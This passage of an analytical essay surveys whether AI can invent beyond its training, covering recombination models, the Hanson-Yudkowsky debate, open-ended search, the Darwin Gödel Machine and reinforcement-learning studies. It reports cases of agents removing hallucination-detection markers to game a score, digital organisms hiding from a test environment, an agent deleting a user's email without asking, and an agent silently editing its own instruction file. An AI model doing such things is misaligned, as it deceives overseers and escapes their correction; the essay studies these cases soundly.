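| Lognormal (the logarithm of the value is normal) | 22 | 403 | About 18 times |
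| Pareto (chance of exceeding x is 1/x²) | 32 | 31,623 | 1,000 times |

If the number of tests grows by a steady percentage each year, the best value found also grows by a steady percentage under a Pareto distribution. Under an exponential distribution, it grows by only a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Jones shows that combining ingredients can make up for this. N ingredients that can each be included or left out give 2ᴺ possible recipes. Since ln(2ᴺ) is N times ln 2, the value of the best recipe rises in proportion to the number of ingredients. Each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes and adds about 0.7 units to the best value, so 20 more ingredients multiply the number of recipes by about a million and add the 13.8 units. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage, so does the best value. If recipe values were lognormal,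 the same process would give runaway growth.

But somebody has to assess all those recipes. With 266 ingredients, there are about as many recipes as atoms in the observable universe. Clancy notes that Jones's model assumes people can sort through the combinations for free and then spend money only on the promising ones. He compares this to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations of ideas never reached his conscious mind. If sorting is not free, testing cannot keep up with the number of combinations, and progress slows. Clancy also describes a model by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, who argue that AI could speed up this search for a while but that any field would eventually accumulate too many ideas for a machine to search.

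The evidence on which distribution is realistic is indirect. If values followed a Pareto distribution, a constant flow of valuable new ideas could sustain steady economic growth, because each would be a large improvement. If large improvements were rarer, most new ideas would add little, so the flow would have to keep rising. Jones finds that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have all risen substantially, which favours the view that large improvements are rarer. But these numbers can rise for other reasons, such as changes in patent law or pressure on academics to publish. AI research might also differ from the economy as a whole.

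Jones's results count against the idea that machines would become far more capable just by testing more combinations. But his model treats recipes as independent, so even a thousand failures give no clue about what to try next. Real researchers learn from failures and build on successes, as the genetic algorithm did with its 20-digit string. The third view is more convincing if machines also get better at choosing what to test. Jones's units also measure productivity rather than danger, and a system three times better than any person at persuasion or hacking could be enough for premise 1.

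### Does one system pull ahead?

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated online whether an AI system could improve itself so quickly that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that help improve each other. The company plans to keep the improvements secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan might work.

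Hanson thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. They were years ahead of everyone else and were using their own tools, but they lost most of their funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because a good tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

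If Hanson is right, recombination makes it harder for one system to pull ahead, because most of the parts belong to other people. According to Hanson, a leader's advantage tends to be larger when success depends on a few crucial choices or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be smaller when competitors can copy each other, share standards or need each other's products. Farming and industry spread widely, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking.

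Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Engelbart's mouse makes a programmer somewhat faster, whereas an AI system that is good at AI research can help design its own successor. Hanson was not sure what recursivity meant, and did not see why AI systems would have more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

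Recent progress in AI offers some support for Hanson. Patel and a student compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data improved mostly through better filtering and better ways to generate artificial text, which seems closer to many small insights than to a few crucial choices. However, the comparison starts two years after the transformer was introduced, so it leaves out the best-known example of a crucial choice.

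Even if progress comes from thousands of small insights, they don't have to come from thousands of independent people. A company could run a hundred thousand copies of a model, have each one try different combinations, and share the results only among the copies. That would give it something like Hanson's large community, without insights leaking to competitors. The copies might be too similar to replace a real community, though, and they would lack customers with problems of their own. Hanson's argument is therefore weaker against AI than against Engelbart's team, but it still gives some reason to doubt that one company would get far ahead of the rest.

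AI researchers still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In a November 2026 debate that Patel hosted and summarised in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20 percent and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50 percent. They agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan.

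Premise 5 does not require a single leader, and a single leader would not necessarily be dangerous. Yudkowsky told Hanson that a mind more powerful than any other could still be friendly if it did not "run around killing people or telling them what to do". Whether it did those things would depend on its goals.

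## Fourth view: open-ended invention has no fixed goal, so the danger is different

Each of the first three views assumes that an inventor is trying to achieve something. Supporters of the fourth view point out that biological evolution produced human intelligence without aiming at it. They call a process open-ended if it keeps inventing without aiming at particular results, and some expect the most capable AI to be open-ended too. If they are right, the main danger may be a system whose inventions nobody can foresee, rather than one that pursues the wrong goal.

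### Novelty search

In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested whether a search can succeed by ignoring its goal. Their program had to evolve a small neural network that could steer a simulated robot through a maze to a goal point. The usual method is to reward robots for finishing close to the goal and to breed from the best. In a maze with dead ends this can fail, because a robot stuck behind a wall near the goal scores better than one that has started on the long way round. Lehman and Stanley call such problems deceptive and compare them to a Chinese finger trap, where you have to push your fingers together before you can get them out.

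Their alternative, novelty search, rewards robots for ending up somewhere new:

1. Run each robot for a fixed time and record where it finishes.
2. Compare that point with the finishing points of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared.
3. Score the robot by how far it is from its nearest neighbours.
4. Add it to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
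5. Breed the next robots from the highest scorers, and repeat.

The score of a robot x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours and dist is the squared distance between two finishing points. With k = 3, a robot that finishes 1, 1 and 2 units from its neighbours scores 2, while one that finishes 10, 10 and 20 units away scores 200. The program checks whether a robot has reached the goal only to know when to stop.

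| Maze | Novelty search | Goal-driven search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and goal-driven search about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal was no better than choosing parents at random. A later comparison, *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), included an even more deceptive maze. Novelty search solved it in 48 of 100 runs, and goal-driven search never solved it. When the task was teaching a two-legged robot to walk, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres for robots rewarded for distance.

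The last row of the table shows how much novelty search depends on its surroundings. With the outer walls gone, a robot could always reach somewhere new by wandering in a slightly different direction, which taught it nothing about mazes. Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It also doesn't tend to refine a solution once it has found one.

### Stepping stones

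In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious a goal is, the less a searcher can learn about which way to go from its distance to the goal. They developed the idea in a 2015 book, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) summarises the book's argument that the stepping stones to a great result may look nothing like the result, so a searcher who collects whatever seems interesting can get further than one who heads straight for the target.

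Their example is POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated agents that cross them. It occasionally moves agents between courses. Some agents eventually cross courses that no agent could learn by training on them directly, because they picked up the necessary skills on other courses.

Recombination is important in this theory, because a stepping stone is a part that someone can use later. The theory also fits Ord's story about geometry, in which nobody in Euclid's time had a reason to relax the fifth axiom. But Lehman and Stanley chose mazes that would mislead a goal-driven search, and not every ambitious problem misleads in that way. In 2026, AI systems settled many famous problems that mathematicians had stated long before. A defender can reply that the proofs relied on theories that other people had developed for other reasons. The defender can then keep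 the thesis as an account of where the parts come from, but has to give up the claim that aiming at a great result prevents anyone from reaching it.

### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, made the idea of open-endedness more precise. They imagine an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another and tries to predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The system is open-ended for that observer if it is both

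- novel: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)
- learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

Suppose a student follows a research laboratory's papers. After ten papers, the student's error might be 2 for the eleventh paper and 5 for the twentieth. After nineteen papers, the error for the twentieth might fall to 3. The rise from 2 to 5 is novelty, and the fall from 5 to 3 is learnability.

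A television that shows random static fails the test because the observer soon learns what static is like and then sees nothing new. A television that somebody keeps switching between unrelated kinds of noise also fails, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one. The result also depends on who is watching. A series of new aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse could not learn from them, and a sufficiently advanced alien would find nothing new in them.

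Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended. By definition it would outperform every person at a wide range of tasks, and people acquire new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention. A fixed dataset is not enough, because an observer who has learned all of it will find nothing new in a model that reproduces it. The system has to form hypotheses, test them and build on the results. They add that a language model could in principle recombine concepts in an open-ended way if something outside the model checked which combinations were valid.

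Not everyone accepts that the definition settles the matter. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) maintains that no rigorous definition exists yet. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated world of language-model agents without preset objectives, points out that most definitions require researchers to say in advance what kinds of novelty they will measure, but an open-ended system may produce other kinds.

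A more serious gap for the risk arguments is that superhuman AI could have a fixed goal even if it has to be open-ended. Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, which kept producing strategies during training that surprised expert players and that experts could learn from. But its training rewarded only winning at Go. Their definition concerns what a system produces, so a system can meet it while pursuing one goal forever. Häggström's paperclip machine would meet it if it kept inventing factories that engineers found surprising and could learn from.

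### Intelligence before goals

A more radical version of the fourth view rejects defining intelligence by goals. In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise Legg and Hutter's account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They argue that setting a goal means posing a problem, so a definition that takes goals as given leaves out whatever intelligence went into finding the problem. They also argue that giving the agent a universal goal that included all others wouldn't help, because any action that served some of those goals would work against the rest.

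Weinbaum and Veitas also object that the definition treats the agent and its environment as separate from the start. When two agents meet, each is part of the other's environment, and their goals may take shape only as they interact. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore want to explain how something becomes intelligent, in a process that forms the agent, its world and its goals together. They compare this process to a baby learning to talk, who at first says nothing clear. They concede that the concept of open-ended intelligence "can never be spoken of clearly", which makes their proposal difficult to test.

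This is a persuasive criticism of what Legg and Hutter left out, but a weaker objection to premise 4, the claim that most goals give a system reasons to seek power. Once a process has formed a goal, an agent that keeps that goal for long enough has the usual reasons to want resources. To avoid this conclusion, Weinbaum and Veitas would need to show that the goals keep changing quickly.

In *Intelligence Reconsidered*, Rao (2017) applies a similar idea to AI risk. Rao defines intelligence as the ability to think interesting thoughts, and attributes fears about AI to people who imagine minds that think only to achieve something. An AI that thought for pleasure would, in Rao's view, be an excellent partner in exploring the universe. But Rao also describes curiosity as an inexhaustible appetite, which would give an AI as much reason to want more computers as the goal of making paperclips would.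 Being interesting to such an AI would not necessarily protect us either, because it might harm us while studying us.

### Control against creativity

Researchers who build open-ended systems have been less optimistic than Rao. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) distinguish three things that simple accounts of a machine and its goal treat as one. The ideal objective is what the designers want, which includes not hurting anyone. The explicit incentives are what the search rewards. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents try to get.

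In evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce, and human desires are the agent incentives that evolved under it. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. The designer of an open-ended search has to guess which incentives will eventually lead to something good, much as a regulator does with an economy, whereas the designer of an ordinary program can at least try to write the ideal objective into the reward.

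Ecoffet and colleagues do not think every such gap is bad. Evolution favoured reason because it helped people survive, and people then used it to question their own desires. If everyone cared only about having as many descendants as possible, love, justice and much else that we value would disappear as inefficient. So it might be desirable for an AI to outgrow the incentives that produced it. This resembles Müller and Cannon's hope that an intelligent machine would revise a bad goal. But Ecoffet and colleagues accept that the orthogonality thesis has fairly strong philosophical support, and they do not predict that an AI would change in a direction we liked.

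They illustrate the conflict between control and creativity with two imaginary societies that want the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, which might include instructions for a biological weapon. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, and the society would probably make little progress. Real attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem without helping with the problem they were meant to solve.

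Computer simulations of evolution have produced similar surprises. In Tierra, a simulated world from the early 1990s, programs copied themselves in a shared memory. The designer wrote only the first self-copying program, and evolution then produced parasites, followed by other programs that exploited the parasites. Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected such stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). In one, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted those that had sped up. The organisms evolved to detect the test environment and stop copying themselves there. In another, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for moving quickly, and some evolved into tall towers that moved quickly by falling over.

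Sims had set a fixed target, and the towers still surprised him. People can fail to foresee what a search will produce even when it has a goal, so the fourth view needs a reason why open-ended systems would be worse.

In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) argue that if a system will always go on to produce something less predictable, passing a safety test today is little evidence about what it will make next year. They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety worsens the third.

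Sheth and colleagues' first argument uses only the novelty half of the definition of open-endedness, which concerns an observer who has stopped learning. The other half, learnability, means that an observer who keeps watching will predict better. Open-endedness is therefore a reason to distrust a single test and to favour continuous monitoring, which they recommend. Monitoring doesn't help if the first harmful product is already a catastrophe, as in their example of a scientific discovery system that comes up with a dangerous biological agent. But safety also depends on how much a system can do, not only on how well people can predict it. Nobody can predict AlphaGo's next move, but the move is harmless because AlphaGo can only place a stone on a board.

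Some of their evidence fits the older arguments better. An agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's email after it ran short of working memory and lost an instruction to ask before acting. The agent was pursuing its task without a constraint it should have had, which had little to do with open-endedness. In another of their cases, which is more relevant, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file governing its own behavior, and people noticed the change only two weeks later.

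### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine does this kind of self-modification on purpose. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a coding agent, which consisted of a language model and some code that gave it tools and a way of working. The agent's job was to improve that code. An older theoretical design, the Gödel machine, would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin version makes the change and measures what happens:

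1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents.
2. A language model reads the parent's record on a coding benchmark and proposes an improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to produce a child.
4. The child takes the benchmark and joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is poor.

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), which re-analyses the published logs, gives the rule for choosing parents. The chance of choosing an agent is proportional to

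σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c)

where s is the share of tasks it solved, c is the number of children it already has, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An agent that solved half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. One that solved a fifth gets about 0.047, so the program is roughly ten times less likely to pick it. But once the better agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are almost level. The rule favours success while leaving every agent some chance of becoming a stepping stone.

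After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, up from 20 percent at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The improvements also carried over to a language model that the program had not used during the search. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, as the theory of stepping stones would predict. A version of the program that always built on its latest agent did worse, although the published logs contain only one run of each version on each benchmark.

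Zhang and colleagues also tried using the system to reduce hallucination, here meaning agents' false claims to have used tools. One agent raised its score by removing the markers the scoring program used to detect those claims. This is the familiar problem of a system gaming its reward, as the boat did when it circled to collect points. Although the system was built for open-ended exploration, its most worrying behavior came from the part that had a fixed target.

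### Who decides what to keep?

The Darwin Gödel Machine has a target because its designers chose the benchmark. They also fixed the archive and the rule for choosing parents, and the system could not edit either. Novelty search has a criterion too. Lehman and Stanley write that it "explicitly maximizes novelty" and that the measure of novelty has to suit the problem. They compared robots by their finishing positions. When they used only each robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Much of the method's success therefore depended on the researchers' choice of what to measure.

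This supports the first view's claim that any search needs some criterion, but the inventions need not share that criterion. The program that bred the robots maximized novelty, but the robots did not seek it. An agent that sought novelty for its own sake would have a lasting goal, and money and computers would help it pursue that goal, as they would help almost any other agent.

Lehman and Stanley were not writing about catastrophe, so the consequences for the premises are inferred from their work. Premise 4 is weaker for an open-ended process whose criterion is not part of the agents it produces. Premise 3, that capable systems may have goals we did not intend, looks stronger, because the designers of such a process do not try to specify what its agents will want. Evolution is a process of this kind, and it produced humans with goals it had never rewarded directly.

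Whoever controls the selection still has some control over the result. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that, in experiments, self-improving agents began to mishandle authorization, although they were instructed to preserve it and nobody had tampered with them. The rule for selecting agents then determined whether the failure stayed active. A designer who could not have predicted the failure could still remove it if the selection rule tested for it.

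Newer systems are handing over more of that control. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, is guided by a measure of whole lines of descent. Another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). A system might eventually extend its own evaluation standards as well. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that this ability would make a system truly open-ended but also difficult to constrain. The people in charge could then no longer rely on the selector to reject what they would have rejected. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open question how independent a judge must be from the system it evaluates.

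## Can language models combine ideas into something new? The controlled studies

The four views disagree partly about whether a language model can go beyond the material it learned from, which experiments can test. This is hard to judge with an ordinary chatbot, because it was trained on much of the internet and nobody can check whether a clever answer was already there. Researchers have therefore built small artificial tasks in which they know exactly which parts a model has learned and can see whether it combines them in new ways.

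### Finding a path between two concepts

In *Combinatorial Creativity*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2025) represented a conceptual space as a network of concepts joined by labelled links. They trained language models on the individual links, then asked them to connect two concepts by a route that included certain labels and avoided others. In a research proposal, a required label might stand for a proper comparison with earlier methods, and a forbidden one for an unrealistic assumption.

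The novelty of a route is

novelty = a · h + b · S

where h is the number of links, S is the average surprise of their labels (the negative logarithm of how common each label is), and a and b are weights. A route that breaks any condition has a usefulness of zero. Otherwise usefulness rises with the number of conditions, and the creativity score is novelty times usefulness. For example, suppose both weights are 1, logarithms are to base 2, and a route has three links whose labels each make up an eighth of the total. Its novelty is 3 + 3 = 6. With a usefulness of 4 it would score 24, but a single forbidden label would reduce that to zero.

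The models had roughly 1, 10 or 100 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Larger models scored better. The smaller ones failed mostly by making up concepts or links, and these errors fell sharply at 100 million parameters. But at every size, the routes became less novel as more conditions were added. Schapiro and colleagues thought this cast doubt on the long-term creative potential of language models in their current form.

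That conclusion goes too far. Adding a condition can only shrink the set of acceptable routes, so even a perfect solver would sometimes have to choose a less novel one. The models were also tiny by current standards.

In 2026 Schapiro and colleagues then tested full-size models with a benchmark called KOMBINE, the source of the "market colony" that combined Adam Smith with bacteria. They gave pairs of unrelated things to 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and to 75 people, and asked for associations, analogies and blends. People scored below nearly every model on all three tasks. The participants were not representative of scientists or artists, who might have done better, and the scoring could not show that an idea was new to the world.

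Models did 10 to 16 percentage points better on associations and analogies than on blends. Their main difficulty with blends was finding a generic space, a description of what both inputs share, which analogies don't need. People also found blends harder.

### Thinking of the punchline first

What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers. To make up this joke, a writer has to think of "sneakers" before "shoes" and "spies", even though it comes last. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, turned this into a task. They used a network in which each "parent" has many "children", and showed models examples consisting of two children followed by the parent they share. The models then had to produce new examples. The score is

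creativity = different outputs that are valid and new / all outputs

If a model writes 1,000 examples, of which 600 copy the training data, 100 are invalid and 50 repeat other new examples, it scores 250/1,000, or 25 percent.

Language models normally learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. In this task, both children come before the parent, so the model can look up the parent they share and gets no practice at choosing the parent first. It then has to learn which children belong together one pair at a time. With 10 parents of 100 children each, there are only 1,000 links between parents and children, but almost 100,000 ordered pairs of siblings.

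Nagarajan and colleagues also trained a model with 2 billion parameters to predict all the tokens of an example at once. It scored nearly five times as high as models trained in the usual way, both on this task and on one that involved finding triangles in a network. The models trained in the usual way failed mainly by repeating their training data.

A second technique attached a random string of characters to each training example. When the researchers later gave the model new random strings, it produced varied and original examples, even though it always picked the most likely token. The researchers do not know why this works.

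These results count against the simplest form of the second view, in which the materials set the limit, because one training method got far more out of the same materials than the other. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the weakness of next-token training as inefficiency and expect the gap to narrow with more data. They did not test models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could write "sneakers" in its notes and then work back to the spies, although the researchers doubt this would search a very large set of possibilities efficiently.

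### Exploring, combining and changing strategy

Developers train reasoning models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics, the reward is usually for a correct final answer. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what a model learns this way, using separate tests for each of Boden's three kinds of creativity.

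For exploration, the model trained on easier problems and was then tested on harder ones of the same type, such as counting rectangles in a twelve-sided figure after training on an eight-sided one. For combination, it trained on two skills separately and was then tested on problems that required both. For example, it might learn to find the highest common factor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial, then have to find the highest common factor of two polynomials.

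For transformation, the method it had practised became unworkable. One problem asks how many n-letter words we can make from the letters a, b and c, with n − 1 copies of each. Going through the cases one by one takes a long time. The shortcut is to count every possible word and subtract the three that use the same letter throughout:

3ⁿ − 3

For five-letter words this gives 243 − 3 = 240.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 1,000 problems for each test. The model explored fairly well. On one type of logic puzzle, it started at 30 percent and gained 61 percentage points on puzzles like those in training and 53 on harder ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points on problems like those in training but only 8 on harder ones. Combining skills was much harder. The model often scored above 69 percent on the separate skills, but on problems that needed both, it usually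 gained a few points at most. The two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points, and these shrank when the researchers replaced either skill with a similar one.

On the transformational problems, accuracy mostly stayed near zero. On one set of matrix problems, practising the standard method lowered the model's accuracy from 70 percent to 40 percent.

This test is easier than what Boden meant by transformation. Counting everything and subtracting the unwanted cases is a standard technique, so the model only had to switch from one known method to another. But the model was small and had little practice. Sun and colleagues also tested the leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, whose scores fell to nearly zero as the problems grew more complex. Those scores are out of date, because AI systems have since settled famous open problems in mathematics. The more useful result is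 that, in training, practising two skills separately did little to teach the model to combine them.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, the original model sets a ceiling. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for this ceiling with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of its tries has this chance of solving a problem within 256:

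1 − 0.99²⁵⁶ ≈ 92 percent

Now imagine two problems. The original model solves each of them on 1 percent of its tries. After reinforcement learning it solves the first on 90 percent of its tries and never solves the second. The averages are then:

| | One try | 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 50% |

The training has made the model far better on a single try, but it can now solve fewer of the problems.

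Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, with several models of between 7 and 32 billion parameters. On a mathematics test called Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than the trained one when each had 128 tries. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the original model's working on 25 of the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution to 24 of them. They also found that the original model had a reasonable probability of producing the trained models' solutions. They concluded that current reinforcement learning does not add fundamentally new reasoning, although a model can learn new methods from a stronger model's solutions.

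Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their task, each function changes a string of letters, and its name gives no clue to how. For instance, func_16 might reverse a string and func_2 might repeat it. Applying func_16 to "abc" and then using func_2 to repeat the result three times gives "cbacbacba". According to a blog summary with the same title (2025), the model first learned each function on its own, using its definition. The researchers then hid the definitions and began reinforcement learning.

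Practising single functions did not teach the model to combine them, which agrees with Sun and colleagues' result. But when the researchers included problems with one function inside another, the model learned to handle combinations it had never seen, including some with more than two functions. Training it to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect.

The skill even carried over to Countdown, a game where the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. The model needed to have Countdown's basic skills already, but it had not been trained to combine them.

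### How both findings can be true

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model produces. If a model solves a type of problem once in 50 tries, 1,000 tries will give it about 20 successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a million, it will probably get none, so training will have nothing to reinforce.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that we cannot say whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities unless we know whether the original model can carry out each step and whether it ever produces a complete solution. Qu found that models which performed every step reliably could still fail to improve if they never reached a complete solution in training. After a modest number of worked examples, they improved substantially.

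This explains much of the disagreement. In a blog post about their experiments, Yuan, Chen and colleagues say the ceiling appears only on tasks where the original model already does fairly well, and their own results show it there too. According to the post, the original model, when given many tries, nearly caught up with the trained one on single functions and partly caught up on pairs. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead however many tries both had. So the training seems to have turned occasional success with pairs into a reliable skill, which then made longer combinations possible.

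The same reasoning may explain a result that conflicts with Yuan and colleagues'. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model arithmetic with 11 scrambled symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model saw examples that worked forwards, backwards or both ways, and then had reinforcement learning on longer problems. Its accuracy on those problems changed as follows:

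| Methods in the examples | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem. The others got better at their one method if there was room to improve, but they never discovered the other. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also asked the model to solve chains of three to five problems, where each answer fed into the next. Reinforcement learning helped only if the model had already seen chains of two. Otherwise it made no progress, although it could solve the separate parts. Qu's account would fit if this model never got a whole chain right, but Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not offer that explanation and describe their result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues'.

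*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides the clearest case of a model going beyond its starting point. The study used an artificial grammar whose basic rules the researchers knew. The original model solved none of the hardest problems in 1,024 tries, but after reinforcement learning it could solve them within 16. The training first strengthened simple steps and then joined them into longer procedures that the model could reuse. This is recombination because the steps came from the original model, though that model could not in practice have produced the result.

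Larger models benefit from practice at combining as well. In *Composition-RL* (2026), researchers joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the answer to the first was part of the second. They then tested the models on chains of three:

| Parameters | Trained on ordinary problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
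| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but training on the separate skills helps less with combined tasks.

How well models combine skills also depends on how the parts fit together. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown and found that models learned balanced expressions before lopsided ones. A balanced expression, such as (a + b) × (c + d), splits into two similar pieces. A lopsided one, such as a − (b ÷ (c + d)), has a single number on the left and the other two operations on the right. Models stayed unreliable on lopsided expressions even when the number of steps was the same.

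These studies weaken the claim that a model's original training puts a fixed limit on what it can invent. A model that masters combining two parts may start to solve some problems that need three, which gives the next round of training something to reward. This is the same compounding that made 1,000 findings yield billions of combinations, except that each round depends on the model succeeding at the one before. None of the studies shows how long this can continue. All of them use problems whose answers a computer can check, so they support premises 1 and 2 mainly for verifiable domains.

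### New ideas that do not work

Universe of Thoughts is a method with a separate search procedure for each of Boden's kinds of creativity. It changes what a model does before it answers and needs no extra training. Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani divide the conditions of a problem into fixed requirements, which a solution must meet, and assumptions, which the model may change. For a one-lane bridge, a fixed requirement might be that cars travelling in opposite directions never meet on it, and an assumption might be that drivers arrive without booking a time.

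Ten PhD students and another language model rated the solutions to the design problems. The creativity score was the average of novelty and usefulness, and feasibility was reported separately. Schapiro and colleagues used the product of novelty and usefulness, which is stricter. On a scale from 0 to 10, an idea that scored 10 for novelty and 0 for usefulness would get 5 with the average but 0 with the product.

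The models often found it harder to develop an idea than to come up with it. Under the transformational procedure, the model sometimes found a promising change to an assumption but failed to work out what followed from it. The results improved substantially when Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani made the model reason through the consequences. If this holds more widely, better reasoning would improve a model's inventions even if the model got no better at thinking of unusual combinations.

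Language models' research proposals have a similar weakness. Schapiro and colleagues discuss two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. The first, from 2024, compared ideas from language models with ideas from experts. The second, from 2025, examined what happened when researchers carried the ideas out. The models' ideas tended to be more novel but less feasible, which Si and colleagues call the ideation-execution gap. Common problems in such proposals include unrealistic assumptions, missing comparisons with existing methods, plans that cost too much and vague instructions.

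Even the novelty of these ideas is disputed. Nagarajan and colleagues cite other work reporting that research ideas from language models are often existing ideas in new words. A reviewer who has not read the original paper may mistake a paraphrase for a discovery. Because of both problems, the selector has to search the literature to see whether an idea is new and run the experiment to see whether it works. The gap may become less important as AI systems learn to do both, but an idea's score on paper is little evidence of whether they can.

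### Different models, similar ideas

A group of inventors produces more if its members think of different things. KOMBINE gives some reason to doubt that different language models do. When Schapiro and colleagues asked models to invent concepts, different models often came up with the same properties for them. Models from the same company gave more similar answers than models from different companies, and blends were more alike than analogies. Jiang and colleagues use the term "artificial hivemind" for language models' tendency to give similar answers to open-ended questions.

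People's answers also differed from the models' in content. Models more often mentioned famous people and places, and linked them with phrases such as "wrote" or "studied by". People more often mentioned everyday objects and feelings, and used verbs of movement. A team of people and models might therefore produce a wider range of answers than either group alone, even though the models scored higher.

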